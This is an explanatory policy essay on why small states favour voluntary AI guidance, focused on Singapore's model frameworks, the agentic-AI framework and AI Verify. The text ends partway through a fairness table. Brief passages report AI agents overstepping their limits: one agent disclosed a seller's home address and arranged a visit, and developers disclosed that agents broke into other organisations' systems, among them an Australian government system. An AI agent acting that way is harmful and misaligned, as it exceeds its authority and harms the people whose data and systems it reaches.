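# Why small states choose voluntary AI guidance over binding rules, and what it achieves

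## What voluntary guidance is and why a small state might prefer it

Governments can influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI) by passing rules and punishing firms that break them, or by publishing voluntary guidance, such as advice, checklists and testing software, that firms can use as they choose. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have relied mainly on voluntary guidance. Estonia's own policy also leans this way, but Estonia belongs to the European Union (EU) and is bound by the EU's AI Act. All four countries are rich and small, and none has written an all-purpose AI statute of its own. This raises the questions of why a small state would choose guidance over rules and whether the guidance has any effect.

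### Terms and countries

Voluntary guidance is a government document or tool that recommends conduct but carries no penalty of its own for ignoring it. For example, Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) recommends that firms report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the framework leaves open how serious an incident has to be. A binding rule is a duty in a law, regulation or licence condition that an authority can enforce. For example, Singapore's parliament banned deepfakes of candidates in election advertising in late 2024. A general AI law is a single statute that covers AI across all sectors. The best known is the EU AI Act of 2024. A sector regulator is an authority responsible for one field, as the Monetary Authority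 of Singapore is for finance.

The line between guidance and rules is less clear than these definitions suggest. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but the code accompanies a binding law that companies must obey even if they decline to sign, as the London policy institute Chatham House explains in *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Guidance with no law behind it can also become a requirement in practice. In *Assurance as Infrastructure* (2026), Lim How Khang, a scholar of law and computing, expects this to happen to some of Singapore's voluntary frameworks because government buyers, insurers and corporate customers will start asking for them. Firms can therefore face anything from no pressure to considerable pressure to follow a document that is legally voluntary.

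The four countries look like this, in round figures:

| | Population | Share of world economy | Large AI models built at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 million | 0.5% | Modest ones, chiefly for Southeast Asian languages |
| Israel | 10 million | 0.5% | Some, from private firms such as AI21 Labs |
| UAE | 11 million | 0.5% | Some, including the state-funded Falcon series |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | 0.04% | None of note; researchers adapt foreign models to Estonian |

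None of them is home to a developer of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Schwab and colleagues checked the first three in July 2026 against a threshold from Californian law, 10^26 computing operations in training, and found no local company above it. They call such countries "middle powers", which is a reasonable term for Israel's military strength or the UAE's oil wealth. For AI policy, a country's share of an AI developer's worldwide sales matters more, so "small state" here means a country whose share is small.

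### What a small market can demand

The best-known argument for guidance starts from a small state's limited control over the models it uses. Schwab and colleagues describe a government that must deal with models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Lim similarly argues that Singapore, as a small open economy, cannot change how frontier models are built through its own statutes alone. The following example uses invented numbers to show how far this argument goes.

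Suppose a developer earns 20 billion dollars a year worldwide, including 100 million (0.5%) in one small state. At a 30% profit margin, it would lose 30 million a year by leaving, so it will stay as long as obeying the state's rules costs less than that. At the same margin, a market that supplies 20% of its sales is worth 1.2 billion a year.

| Invented figures, dollars per year | State with 0.5% of sales | Market with 20% of sales |
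|---|---|---|
| Sales there | 100 million | 4 billion |
| Profit there | 30 million | 1.2 billion |
| Profit after a documentation duty costing 5 million | 25 million: stays | 1.195 billion: stays |
| Profit after a redesign costing 40 million | loss of 10 million: leaves | 1.16 billion: stays |

A small state can impose duties on foreign developers only if they are inexpensive to meet. It could require documentation by law, backed by fines, and a developer would comply, if reluctantly. But it could not, acting alone, get the developer to redesign its model. Limited leverage is therefore a good reason not to order foreign developers to rebuild their models, but a government that makes documentation voluntary needs some other justification.

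The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. The redesign breaks even at about 0.67% of sales, so this state falls just short. If the 40 million is a one-off cost that the developer can spread over two years, it stays. Four states of the same size with the same rule would together be worth 120 million, enough to justify the redesign. But if the developer has to put the redesign into the one model it sells everywhere, and customers elsewhere like the result slightly less, losing just 1% of worldwide profit would cost it 60 million, twice what the small state is worth.

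Instead of leaving, a developer can hold back a feature or release it late, which costs the developer less but is still unwelcome to a government that wants its economy to adopt AI quickly. This applies to developers abroad. Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use in a product or service, are mostly local banks, hospitals and employers with customers and licences in the country. They can't leave, because a market worth half a percent of a foreign developer's sales is nearly the whole business for many of them.

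### The other reasons for advice

Firms with offices in a country can leave too, and a business hub has more to lose if they do than if a foreign seller withdraws. Lim argues that predictable regulation and trusted institutions help bring international firms' AI operations to Singapore. The evidence that AI rules drive companies out is weak. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the EU's planned law to slow innovation and 16% reported considering a halt to AI development or a move abroad. The 16% figure combines two different decisions and records what firms were considering two years before the law passed, so it doesn't show how many left. Predictability doesn't obviously favour guidance either, since a clear statute is more predictable than a framework with undefined terms.

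A small state may also lack the experts to run a binding regime. Even the EU, with 450 million consumers, has struggled to explain in time how to comply with its own law. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that draft guidelines on "high-risk" systems arrived only weeks before the rules were originally due to apply, and that the technical standards for complying with them still did not exist in September 2026. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, calls the pool of qualified outside model evaluators thin. A country of a few million people can expect worse on both counts. A shortage of experts explains why a small state would avoid inventing a big regime of its own, but it doesn't quite explain why it would choose guidance, since it could also copy a larger country's law or hand the work to sector regulators that already have inspectors.

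The risk of fixing a bad rule early is the argument I'd expect to persuade a sceptic, and the EU again supplies the evidence.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, recounts how lawmakers first built the AI Act around how people use AI systems, sorted by risk, then had to add a separate category for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared midway through the process, in November 2022. That category already has gaps. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than a set amount of computing, but Slaughter and May observes that a small model trained on a large one's outputs can pick up many of the large one's abilities while staying under the limit. By contrast, a ministry can reissue guidance in months without going to parliament. Lim describes Singapore's regulators as learning what works in practice before they decide what to mandate. The drawback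 is whatever harm occurs in the meantime, and the method assumes that regulators do eventually mandate something.

Small states also want their rules to fit those of larger states, but the larger states disagree. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, while South Korea's is 10^26, with two further conditions. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds has special duties in Europe and none in Korea, and a third threshold from a country of six million would not help. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected countries with close trade ties to the EU to avoid requirements that clash with European ones, because the clash would hinder trade. Voluntary guidance avoids such clashes because it creates no legal requirements. If the large markets agreed on one set of rules, though, small states that want compatible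 rules would have a reason to copy them, including the penalties.

Finally, voluntary guidance can help a small state gain standing as a go-between. Tran calls Singapore's version "selective alignment": the government cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects without joining any bloc. On this account, outsiders cannot see how a large model reaches its answers, so they come to rely on certificates, audits and other procedures, which a neutral country can supply to all sides. A binding law modelled on one bloc's would undermine that neutrality. The account is plausible, though Tran notes that it is not a full causal theory. Whether other governments treat Singapore as a broker is an empirical question.

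### Two less flattering explanations

A cynic would say that governments publish guidance because companies prefer recommendations to duties. On this view, ministries that want investment consult investors, and the resulting policy looks the same as one chosen out of prudence. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that a bigger AI industry goes with softer rules, but leave the question open. But AI firms don't always oppose regulation. Crum argues that they need governments to vouch for their products, because customers won't take a company's word that its system is safe. That may strengthen the cynic's case, since government guidance would give a firm some of that trust without any of the liability.

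A government may issue voluntary guidance because it is waiting to learn more or because it is deferring to industry, and the published framework can be identical in both cases. Its later behaviour might reveal the reason. Once a harm is clear and the remedy is cheap, a government that was waiting to learn should make the remedy compulsory, while one that was deferring to industry will keep recommending it.

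The other unflattering explanation is free-riding. If a large regulator forces developers to make their models safer, and they sell the same models everywhere, a small state benefits without drafting a law, hiring inspectors or provoking opposition. This isn't irrational, but it depends on European rules changing what developers sell elsewhere, which people have debated since before the AI Act existed.

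### The Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders the "Brussels Effect". The effect is *de facto* when companies that have to meet EU rules in Europe find it simplest to meet them everywhere, and *de jure* when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Apple and Google came to apply its standards worldwide, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

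With the invented numbers, the *de facto* effect takes two steps. The developer first decides that a market worth 1.2 billion a year justifies the cost of compliance. It then decides whether to keep a second, non-compliant version for everyone else. The effect occurs only if that second version would cost more than it saves, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

Critics say AI does not meet the condition. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, that the GDPR made firms rebuild their data systems, after which a weaker parallel system made no economic sense. Much of what the AI Act requires, he argues, is paperwork around a model that stays the same. A company can send risk assessments to European customers and the legal minimum to everyone else, at very little extra cost. Crum adds that users can switch between AI applications quite easily,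 and that providers can tailor applications to each country, as makers of phone apps already do.

Safety changes to the model itself are harder to limit to one region. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that a compliant version may have to diverge from the original early in development, after which the company maintains two technical systems. Running a different model for each region also takes a great deal of computing power, and Slaughter and May describes the cost as often prohibitive.

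There is now a case to look at. In August 2026 the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began building imperceptible watermarks into the text its new models write. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* puts the scope as "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) confirms that the company designed the change to meet the AI Act. Someone using a new Claude model in Singapore therefore gets marked text although no Singaporean rule requires it. Slaughter and May cautions that Anthropic may simply have been saving computing power by not serving separate models. That caution rather supports the reply, since a high cost of separation is precisely what the theory needs. (Siegmann and Anderljung had given the worldwide spread of AI labels only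 a "modest chance" in 2022, and for a different reason: they thought removing a label might look dishonest.)

A single watermark is not enough to establish a trend, and Slaughter and May calls the overall evidence for an AI Brussels Effect mixed. South Korea has passed a law that somewhat resembles the AI Act and Brazil has proposed one, while the US federal government, Britain and China have chosen lighter approaches. Developers may also respond by keeping a feature out of Europe, in which case the small state gets the unmodified product.

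If the reply is right, free-riding works better for some duties than for others. A small state can get expensive changes to the model that it had no hope of demanding. It won't get the risk assessments and incident reports, because those go to Brussels, though they are cheap duties that it could have imposed itself. Christoph wants to narrow the gap with a standard summary of each safety evaluation, stating which version of the model the testers examined, how much access they had and which methods they used. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then rely on it without repeating the work. He thinks the appeal is greatest for countries that import AI, as all four states here do.

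### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, gives the classic explanation of why a firm would follow advice that it can safely ignore. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most dealings between regulators and firms take place, officials persuade. If a firm won't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a fine, then criminal charges, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. When the firm starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down.

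The severe measures at the top of the design give the persuasion at the base its force. Persuasion takes few resources, and well-meaning firms respond to it because they want to do the right thing. Calculating firms respond because they expect harsher measures if they don't. The regulator rarely has to use the severe measures, but calculating firms will stop listening if it lacks them or if nobody believes it would use them. It also has to be able to see which firms are ignoring it, so that it knows when to escalate.

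Lim uses similar reasoning for Singapore, whose approach he says depends on a credible mechanism for intervention. He cites the election deepfake ban, which parliament passed in about five weeks, as a sign of that credibility. Financial regulators can use the full pyramid. They license the banks they advise, so their recommendations carry the threat of every measure above them. Even their reach is limited. Schwab and colleagues note that a duty to report fraud applies only when there is fraud, so an AI model that fails in some new way may not trigger it.

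The pyramid is much shorter for a foreign developer. The worst a small state can do is shut it out, which in the example above would cost the developer 30 million a year. The developer will follow guidance that costs a few million, but has little to fear from ignoring guidance that costs more than 30 million. So the same guidance may have real force with a local bank but hardly any with the foreign company that built the bank's model.

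### Three tests

Whether voluntary guidance works depends on what it was meant to do. The reasons above suggest three purposes, and each needs a different kind of evidence to show whether it was met.

The first test is whether organisations use the guidance and change their conduct because of it. Use is easier to show, and a credible count of users, compared with the number of firms the guidance addresses, would be enough. Downloads and lists of member companies are weaker evidence, since a firm can join a list and do nothing. Changed conduct is harder to show because careful firms tend to sign up first and might have behaved just as well without the guidance. Good evidence would be a firm that found a fault through a government testing tool and fixed it or delayed a launch, or a comparison between firms that used the guidance and similar firms that didn't.

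The second test is influence on other governments, which bears on the go-between argument. Passing it requires traceable borrowing, such as another government adopting the wording, structure or test methods of the small state's framework, or a foreign regulator accepting an evaluation done in the small state. Resemblance between two countries' frameworks isn't enough, because both may have drawn on the same international principles. Lim regards foreign acceptance of evaluations as essential, since a test result that no one abroad recognises is worth little to the firm that paid for it. Joint statements and seats on committees count for less.

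The third test is credibility on frontier risk, the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or systems that escape human control. A small state has the least bargaining power here. Lim concedes that an approach built around local deployers struggles with a failure inside the model or an attack launched from abroad, because there may be no one in the country to hold responsible. A government would pass this test if it could show that a frontier developer let government testers examine a model and then changed something or postponed a release because of what they found, or if it had binding power to act on the results. It would not pass with a framework that describes the dangers accurately but leaves every decision to the developer.

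## Singapore's model frameworks, 2019 to 2026

Singapore has published three voluntary model frameworks for AI since 2019 and revised two of them. The first covers AI that makes or supports decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The second covers generative AI, and the third AI agents, which plan and take actions with little human input. Ministers have said that binding rules may follow, and since October 2025 members of parliament have kept asking what would prompt them.

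### From decisions to agents

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy regulator, released the first framework, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. Lists of ethical principles for AI were already common, and PDPC intended the framework to turn such principles into measures businesses could carry out. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, read the Davos launch as both an advertisement that Singapore was open for business and a claim to be an early mover that would insist on some minimum standards.

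The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) kept the same structure. It is meant for organisations that deploy AI at scale, so a firm whose office software gains an AI feature in an update can ignore it. The PDPC starts from two principles: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should put human interests first. Its advice covers who inside the firm is responsible, how far people should be involved in each decision, how to manage data and models, and what to tell customers.

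The advice on human involvement is the most concrete. A person can make every decision with the AI only recommending ("human-in-the-loop"), supervise and take over when something goes wrong ("human-over-the-loop"), or stay out of it ("human-out-of-the-loop"). To choose, the firm estimates how likely its system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. In the PDPC's worked example, an online shop that recommends food can run its system without human involvement, because a bad recommendation does little damage when the customer still decides whether to buy. A doctor using AI to suggest diagnoses should keep the final decision. Most real cases fall between these two, and in those the firm has to define "harm" for itself.

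The 2020 revision added company examples and a self-assessment guide. It also advised firms to consider whether a harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it isn't in high-speed financial trading. In one example, Mastercard scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a council of senior executives, while low-risk projects go ahead without review.

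The 2024 framework for generative AI is broader. *Governing AI* (2025), an article in ETHOS, a journal for Singapore's civil servants, lists the framework's nine subjects. They include data, security, testing and incident reporting, as well as AI for the public good and research on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). A shop can test its chatbot but can do very little about alignment research. Part of the framework is therefore an agenda for governments and model developers, and an ordinary firm would struggle to use all of it as a checklist.

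The agentic framework of January 2026 returns to a narrower audience, organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and also serves as the PDPC, published it. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it at Davos, and her ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The main change from 2020 is in what can go wrong. A person can refuse a system's bad recommendation, but an agent can delete a file or pay a bill before anyone has looked, so the new advice is largely about which tools and data the agent should have.

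IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) names PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google among the firms in the new case studies. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* puts their number at more than ten, and mentions new advice on systems with several agents, on agents supplied by third parties, and on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine that has usually been right. The case studies are evidence that large firms can do what IMDA recommends, but they don't show how many firms do it.

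### A shop that lets an agent issue refunds

An invented example shows what the agentic framework involves in practice. An online clothes shop gets 400 refund requests a day. Its agent, built on a model rented from a foreign developer, reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the returns policy, sends the money and emails the customer.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts, and the first is about limiting risks in advance. The damage an agent could do depends on factors such as whether it handles sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood of damage depends on how much freedom the agent has, how complex its task is and how exposed it is to outsiders. The refund agent is risky on most of these counts. It moves money, sees names and addresses, and reads messages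 from strangers, any of whom could try to trick it.

IMDA recommends restricting an agent to the tools and data it needs and having it follow a written procedure. The shop could let the agent open only the order in question and send money only to the card that paid, up to the original price. If a customer talks the agent into refunding $5,000 for a $40 shirt, the payment system rejects the request. The agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person or department, and its powers shouldn't exceed those of whoever authorised it. If a clerk can refund up to $200, the clerk's agent shouldn't be able to refund $300. The shop also needs a way to take the agent offline.

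The advice on human approval, in the second part on accountability, is the hardest to apply. IMDA tells firms to define checkpoints for human approval, and suggests them for high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Read literally, that means an employee approves every refund and every email. At two minutes each, 400 refunds a day would take more than 13 hours of staff time, which would leave the shop little reason to use an agent.

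Elsewhere in the same document, IMDA describes a looser arrangement in which a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. It also concedes that continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. So the shop could reasonably set a limit. If 380 of the 400 requests are for $50 or less, a $50 limit leaves 20 for an employee to check, which takes 40 minutes, but up to $19,000 a day goes out unchecked. IMDA suggests no figure, so a shop with a $5,000 limit could also claim to be following the framework.

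With the $50 limit, the shop might sort the agent's actions like this:

| What the agent does | Who approves | What the shop logs |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | Nobody | Which record the agent opened, and when |
| Refunds $30 to the card that paid | Nobody | Order, amount, reason and each step the agent took |
| Refunds $180 | An employee | The same, plus who approved it |
| Handles a customer's sixth refund in a month | An employee, because the pattern is unusual | The same, plus an alert |
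| Tries to open another customer's order | Nobody can approve this, and the system blocks it | The attempt, plus an alert that pauses the agent |

Approval does little if the employee doesn't read the request, and someone who has just approved 19 sound refunds may not look hard at the twentieth. IMDA recommends short requests instead of raw logs, training in how agents typically fail, and regular checks on the approvals. It also wants firms to settle who is responsible for what. At the shop, management would set the $50 limit, the product team would test the agent, and the contract would spell out the supplier's security and data obligations.

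The third part covers technical controls. Before launch, the shop should test the agent in a realistic copy of its systems, with a dummy payment service, to check whether it pays the right amount, whether it refers large refunds to an employee, and how it responds when the payment service returns an error. IMDA advises running such tests many times, because an agent can respond differently to the same request. It also advises examining every step, because an agent could open three strangers' orders and still pay the correct refund. The shop should then release the agent to a small group of users first and keep monitoring it. Logging should concentrate on risky actions such as financial transactions and changes to databases. The framework sets no period for keeping the logs and does not recommend that firms show them to any authority.

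The fourth part is end-user responsibility, which for the shop's customers mostly means being informed. At the start of the conversation, the shop should tell them that they are dealing with an agent and what the agent can decide. It should also explain how it uses their data and give them a human contact in case the agent malfunctions or they disagree with its decision. IMDA suggests telling users their own responsibilities, such as double-checking what the agent says. Staff who work with the agent need training, partly so that they can still process a refund without it.

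### If the shop ignores all of it

IMDA can't fine the shop for ignoring the framework and will probably never find out that it did. But ordinary law still applies, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The effect of that accountability depends on who suffers the harm. If the agent pays a fraudster, the shop loses its own money. If the agent refuses a valid refund, the customer can rely on the contract or on sales law, much as if a clerk had refused. If it reveals a customer's address, the shop may have breached the Personal Data Protection Act. Allen and colleagues add that victims can sue in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), although Singapore has no product liability law.

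So the shop has good reason to cap refunds even without IMDA's guidance. It has less reason to protect other people, who may not notice the harm or may find it too small to sue over. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) recounts how, in October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Rules about access to data would do the most good in cases like this.

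Following the framework might help the shop in a dispute. The PDPC wrote in 2020 that adopting its framework would help a firm show that it handles data accountably, but warned that firms must still obey the law. A shop without logs would struggle to explain its agent's actions. But it is unclear whether a court would treat ignoring the agentic framework as carelessness. In August 2026, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to firms that deploy autonomous agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied by restating the framework's advice on oversight and risk controls, and did not specify a legal standard.

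### The government's reasons for not legislating

The ETHOS article gives the longest account of the official case. It argues that no government can anticipate every risk in such a fast-moving field, that laws passed prematurely may not work, and that any regulation has to be practical and enforceable. It also notes that existing law covers many harms. The government can order corrections to false news whether or not AI wrote it, and employers are responsible for biased treatment of staff even when the bias comes from a model. Parliament can fill gaps, as it did when it amended the Penal Code to cover threats to distribute intimate images.

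Ministers have also said that not enough is known yet. Teo said in July 2026 that the errors and risks of AI agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). According to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a May 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, officials have found it useful to test their assumptions through voluntary frameworks first.

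This is a reasonable case against a general AI law, but a weaker one against small, specific rules. A duty to tell customers that they are dealing with an agent doesn't depend on a better understanding of agents. It would be easy to write, and an inspector could check it by messaging a shop and asking for a refund. The better argument against it is that customers who aren't told usually suffer little harm.

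The ETHOS article concedes that dealing with harm afterwards is different from preventing it, which leaves a gap in the argument from existing law. The Personal Data Protection Act gives a customer some recourse after an agent has leaked an address, while following IMDA's advice on permissions would have kept the agent from having the address.

To treat voluntary guidance as a test, the government would also need to know roughly how many firms follow the frameworks and whether their agents cause fewer problems. IMDA invites feedback and case studies, but it wants the case studies to show good practice, so firms whose agents have gone wrong have little reason to send one in.

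### What MPs asked

In October 2025, Andre Low asked what specific plan the government had to regulate agentic AI and whether it would include new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that existing laws and guidelines covered many of the risks, which it called "extensions of existing challenges", and that it was reviewing its frameworks and running trials.

The following February, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools, and how the ministry would audit models against the Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured, but it didn't describe any audits.

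In May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked most directly what triggers would turn the agentic framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and how the ministry would ensure accountability without explicit disclosure requirements. MDDI (2026) said that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen without human review, which is firmer than the framework's wording. On triggers, it said only that it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

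Two weeks later, the strategy update promised that the government would not hesitate to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" and would assess the need for "horizontal AI legislation", meaning a general AI law. That wasn't much of a change, since the ETHOS article had said in January 2025 that the government would monitor developments to assess the need for such a law.

In July, Alex Yeo took up the strategy's phrase and asked which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulation. MDDI (2026) listed three considerations: how the technology is deployed, the nature of the harm, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. The ministry said that if existing measures fell short and officials could design a suitable response, the government would introduce it promptly, and gave the ban on deepfakes of election candidates as an example. It added that sector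 guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for future policy. It did not explain more directly how advice might become rules.

Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as hiring. The ministry cited the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which will require employers to follow fair and merit-based practices whether or not they use AI. The Act covers the fairness of the outcome but doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the decision. When Cai asked in August whether the ministry would move to mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, it referred him to the July answer.

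The language grew stronger in the autumn, as AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In a LinkedIn post on 17 September, reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026), Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from building aircraft to managing airports. She argued that neither passengers nor crew would board without them. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote.

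Aviation is a striking comparison for this government to choose because aviation rules, such as those on aircraft maintenance, are binding. The comparison also suits a small state, since aviation authorities work from internationally agreed standards and a country of six million doesn't have to invent its own. But the Singaporean measures Teo listed in the same post (a testing toolkit, a research institute and the model frameworks) were all voluntary, and she gave no date for anything stricter.

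On 2 October she stated the principle more precisely, saying that safeguards and human oversight should be stronger "the bigger the potential impact of an AI-enabled action" (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*). Four days later, answering MPs' questions prompted by an AI agent's breach of an Australian government system, she told parliament that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

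AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) also reports that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in her ministry, said the next day that the risks of agentic AI were "extensions of existing challenges". He said the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to more autonomous systems while monitoring international developments. Low had received an almost identically worded answer a year earlier.

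New measures followed on 14 October: a guide to testing agents, an accreditation scheme for testing firms, and a taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats. None of them puts a duty on firms that deploy AI.

Parliament returned to the subject on 4 November, when Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, also a senior minister of state, supported the aim. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), she said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether a registry might eventually be needed. By early December the government had announced neither a general AI law nor a date for deciding on one.

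### Whether firms have anything to fear

The three factors from July are too vague for a firm to act on. An AI developer can work out before training whether its next model will cross the EU's computing threshold, but a shop has no similar way to apply "the nature of harm". Two sensible lawyers could disagree about how the factors apply to the refund agent, and no one has said who in government makes the assessment or how often.

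The third factor also makes a rule unlikely in most cases. Nearly every harm an agent could do falls under some existing law, so the government can usually say that existing measures are enough until a visible failure shows otherwise. Even then, it has promised to act only if it can design a suitable response.

Suppose the controls would cost the refund shop $40,000 now, or $50,000 if it had to add them in a hurry under a new law. Ignoring the fraud they would prevent, waiting is cheaper unless the shop thinks the law is more than 80% likely. Nothing ministers said between October 2025 and November 2026 would justify an estimate that high.

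A new law would also cover every shop, including those that had followed the guidance all along. Under the enforcement pyramid, by contrast, only a firm that refuses to cooperate faces tougher treatment. Because one shop's behaviour barely affects whether the government legislates, a shop that cares only about cost will leave it to others to follow the guidance.

A government can benefit from being vague about when it will regulate. Firms can stay just under a precise threshold, and a government that commits to one may have to regulate when it no longer sees the need. Allen and colleagues also argue that Singapore can legislate quickly, as with the deepfake ban, while the process in other countries is slower and more contested. A company whose product could cause a public scandal, for example by impersonating politicians, therefore has reason to take the possibility of a new law seriously,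 though a clothes shop whose agent might leak a few addresses probably doesn't.

The government could be more specific without setting a technical threshold. For example, it could promise to make disclosure compulsory if a survey in 2028 found that fewer than four in five customer-service agents identified themselves. Firms would then know what the government was measuring and when, and the government would have to find out how many firms follow its advice. The government's next scheduled publication in this area, the taskforce's report, is due in the first half of 2027 and will contain practical guidelines and best practices.

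## AI Verify and who has used it

A firm that follows the model frameworks may want to prove it to a customer or business partner. IMDA and the PDPC released the AI Verify toolkit for this purpose in May 2022 and published its source code in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now maintains the toolkit. AI Verify combines a checklist on how the firm builds and manages its AI system with software that tests the model.

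### The checklist

The checklist in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the wider good of society and the environment. For each one, it lists outcomes a firm should reach, processes for reaching them, and documents that would count as evidence. One outcome under transparency is that people affected by an AI system can find out its purpose and limits. A firm can work towards this by writing a policy on how it communicates with consumers. The policy itself is the evidence, so a firm could truthfully tick this item even if its policy were badly written.

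The first version had 85 checks. The foundation revised the checklist in May 2025 to cover generative AI, and it now has 106, ranging from 17 on safety to one on explainability. The firm answers yes, no or not applicable to each. It can do this itself or bring in an outside auditor.

AI Verify Foundation's sample *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) shows the result for an invented company whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. The company answered yes to 32 checks, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. Some of the gaps would worry a bank's customers, such as having no adequate logs of the model's decisions and not assessing security risks at the start of the project. The report lists recommendations beside the gaps, often that the company consider whether the risk is acceptable. It has no overall score or pass mark.

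### The technical tests

The software tests only explainability, robustness and fairness, so the report on the other eight principles rests entirely on the checklist. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* explains that the user uploads a model, test data and the correct answers to a program on the firm's own computer. The program feeds data to the model and records its predictions without examining the model's internal workings. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, it accepts models that work on images or tables of data. It needs the model as a file, which a firm that rents its model from a supplier may not have.

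The explainability test estimates how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. One method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In the sample report, the inputs to the loan model include income, loan amount, gender and race. The text beside the chart advises the company on whether to share these factors with stakeholders, but does not discuss whether a lender should use race at all. It suggests grouping the factors into broader categories if sharing them would reveal confidential information.

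For robustness, the program alters the test data and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Accuracy in the specimen falls from 50% to 26%, and the recommendation is to train the model on noisier data. The 50% is arguably the bigger problem, since a coin would do as well on a yes-or-no question. (The foundation used a mock model, so no real borrower suffered.)

### One fairness test, with numbers

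The fairness test compares a model's errors between groups. Suppose a lender gets applications from 1,000 creditworthy people in each of two groups, and from 125 people in group A and 225 in group B who would default. Its model wrongly rejects 10% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 18% in group B, and correctly rejects 80% of the would-be defaulters in both groups.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B | Gap |
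|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Creditworthy applicants the model rejects | 100 | 180 | |
| Applicants who would default | 125 | 225 | |
| Would-be defaulters the model rejects | 100 | 180 | |
| Share of creditworthy applicants rejected | 10% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Share of rejected applicants who would have repaid | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Share of approved applicants who default | 2.7% | 5.2% | 0.025 |

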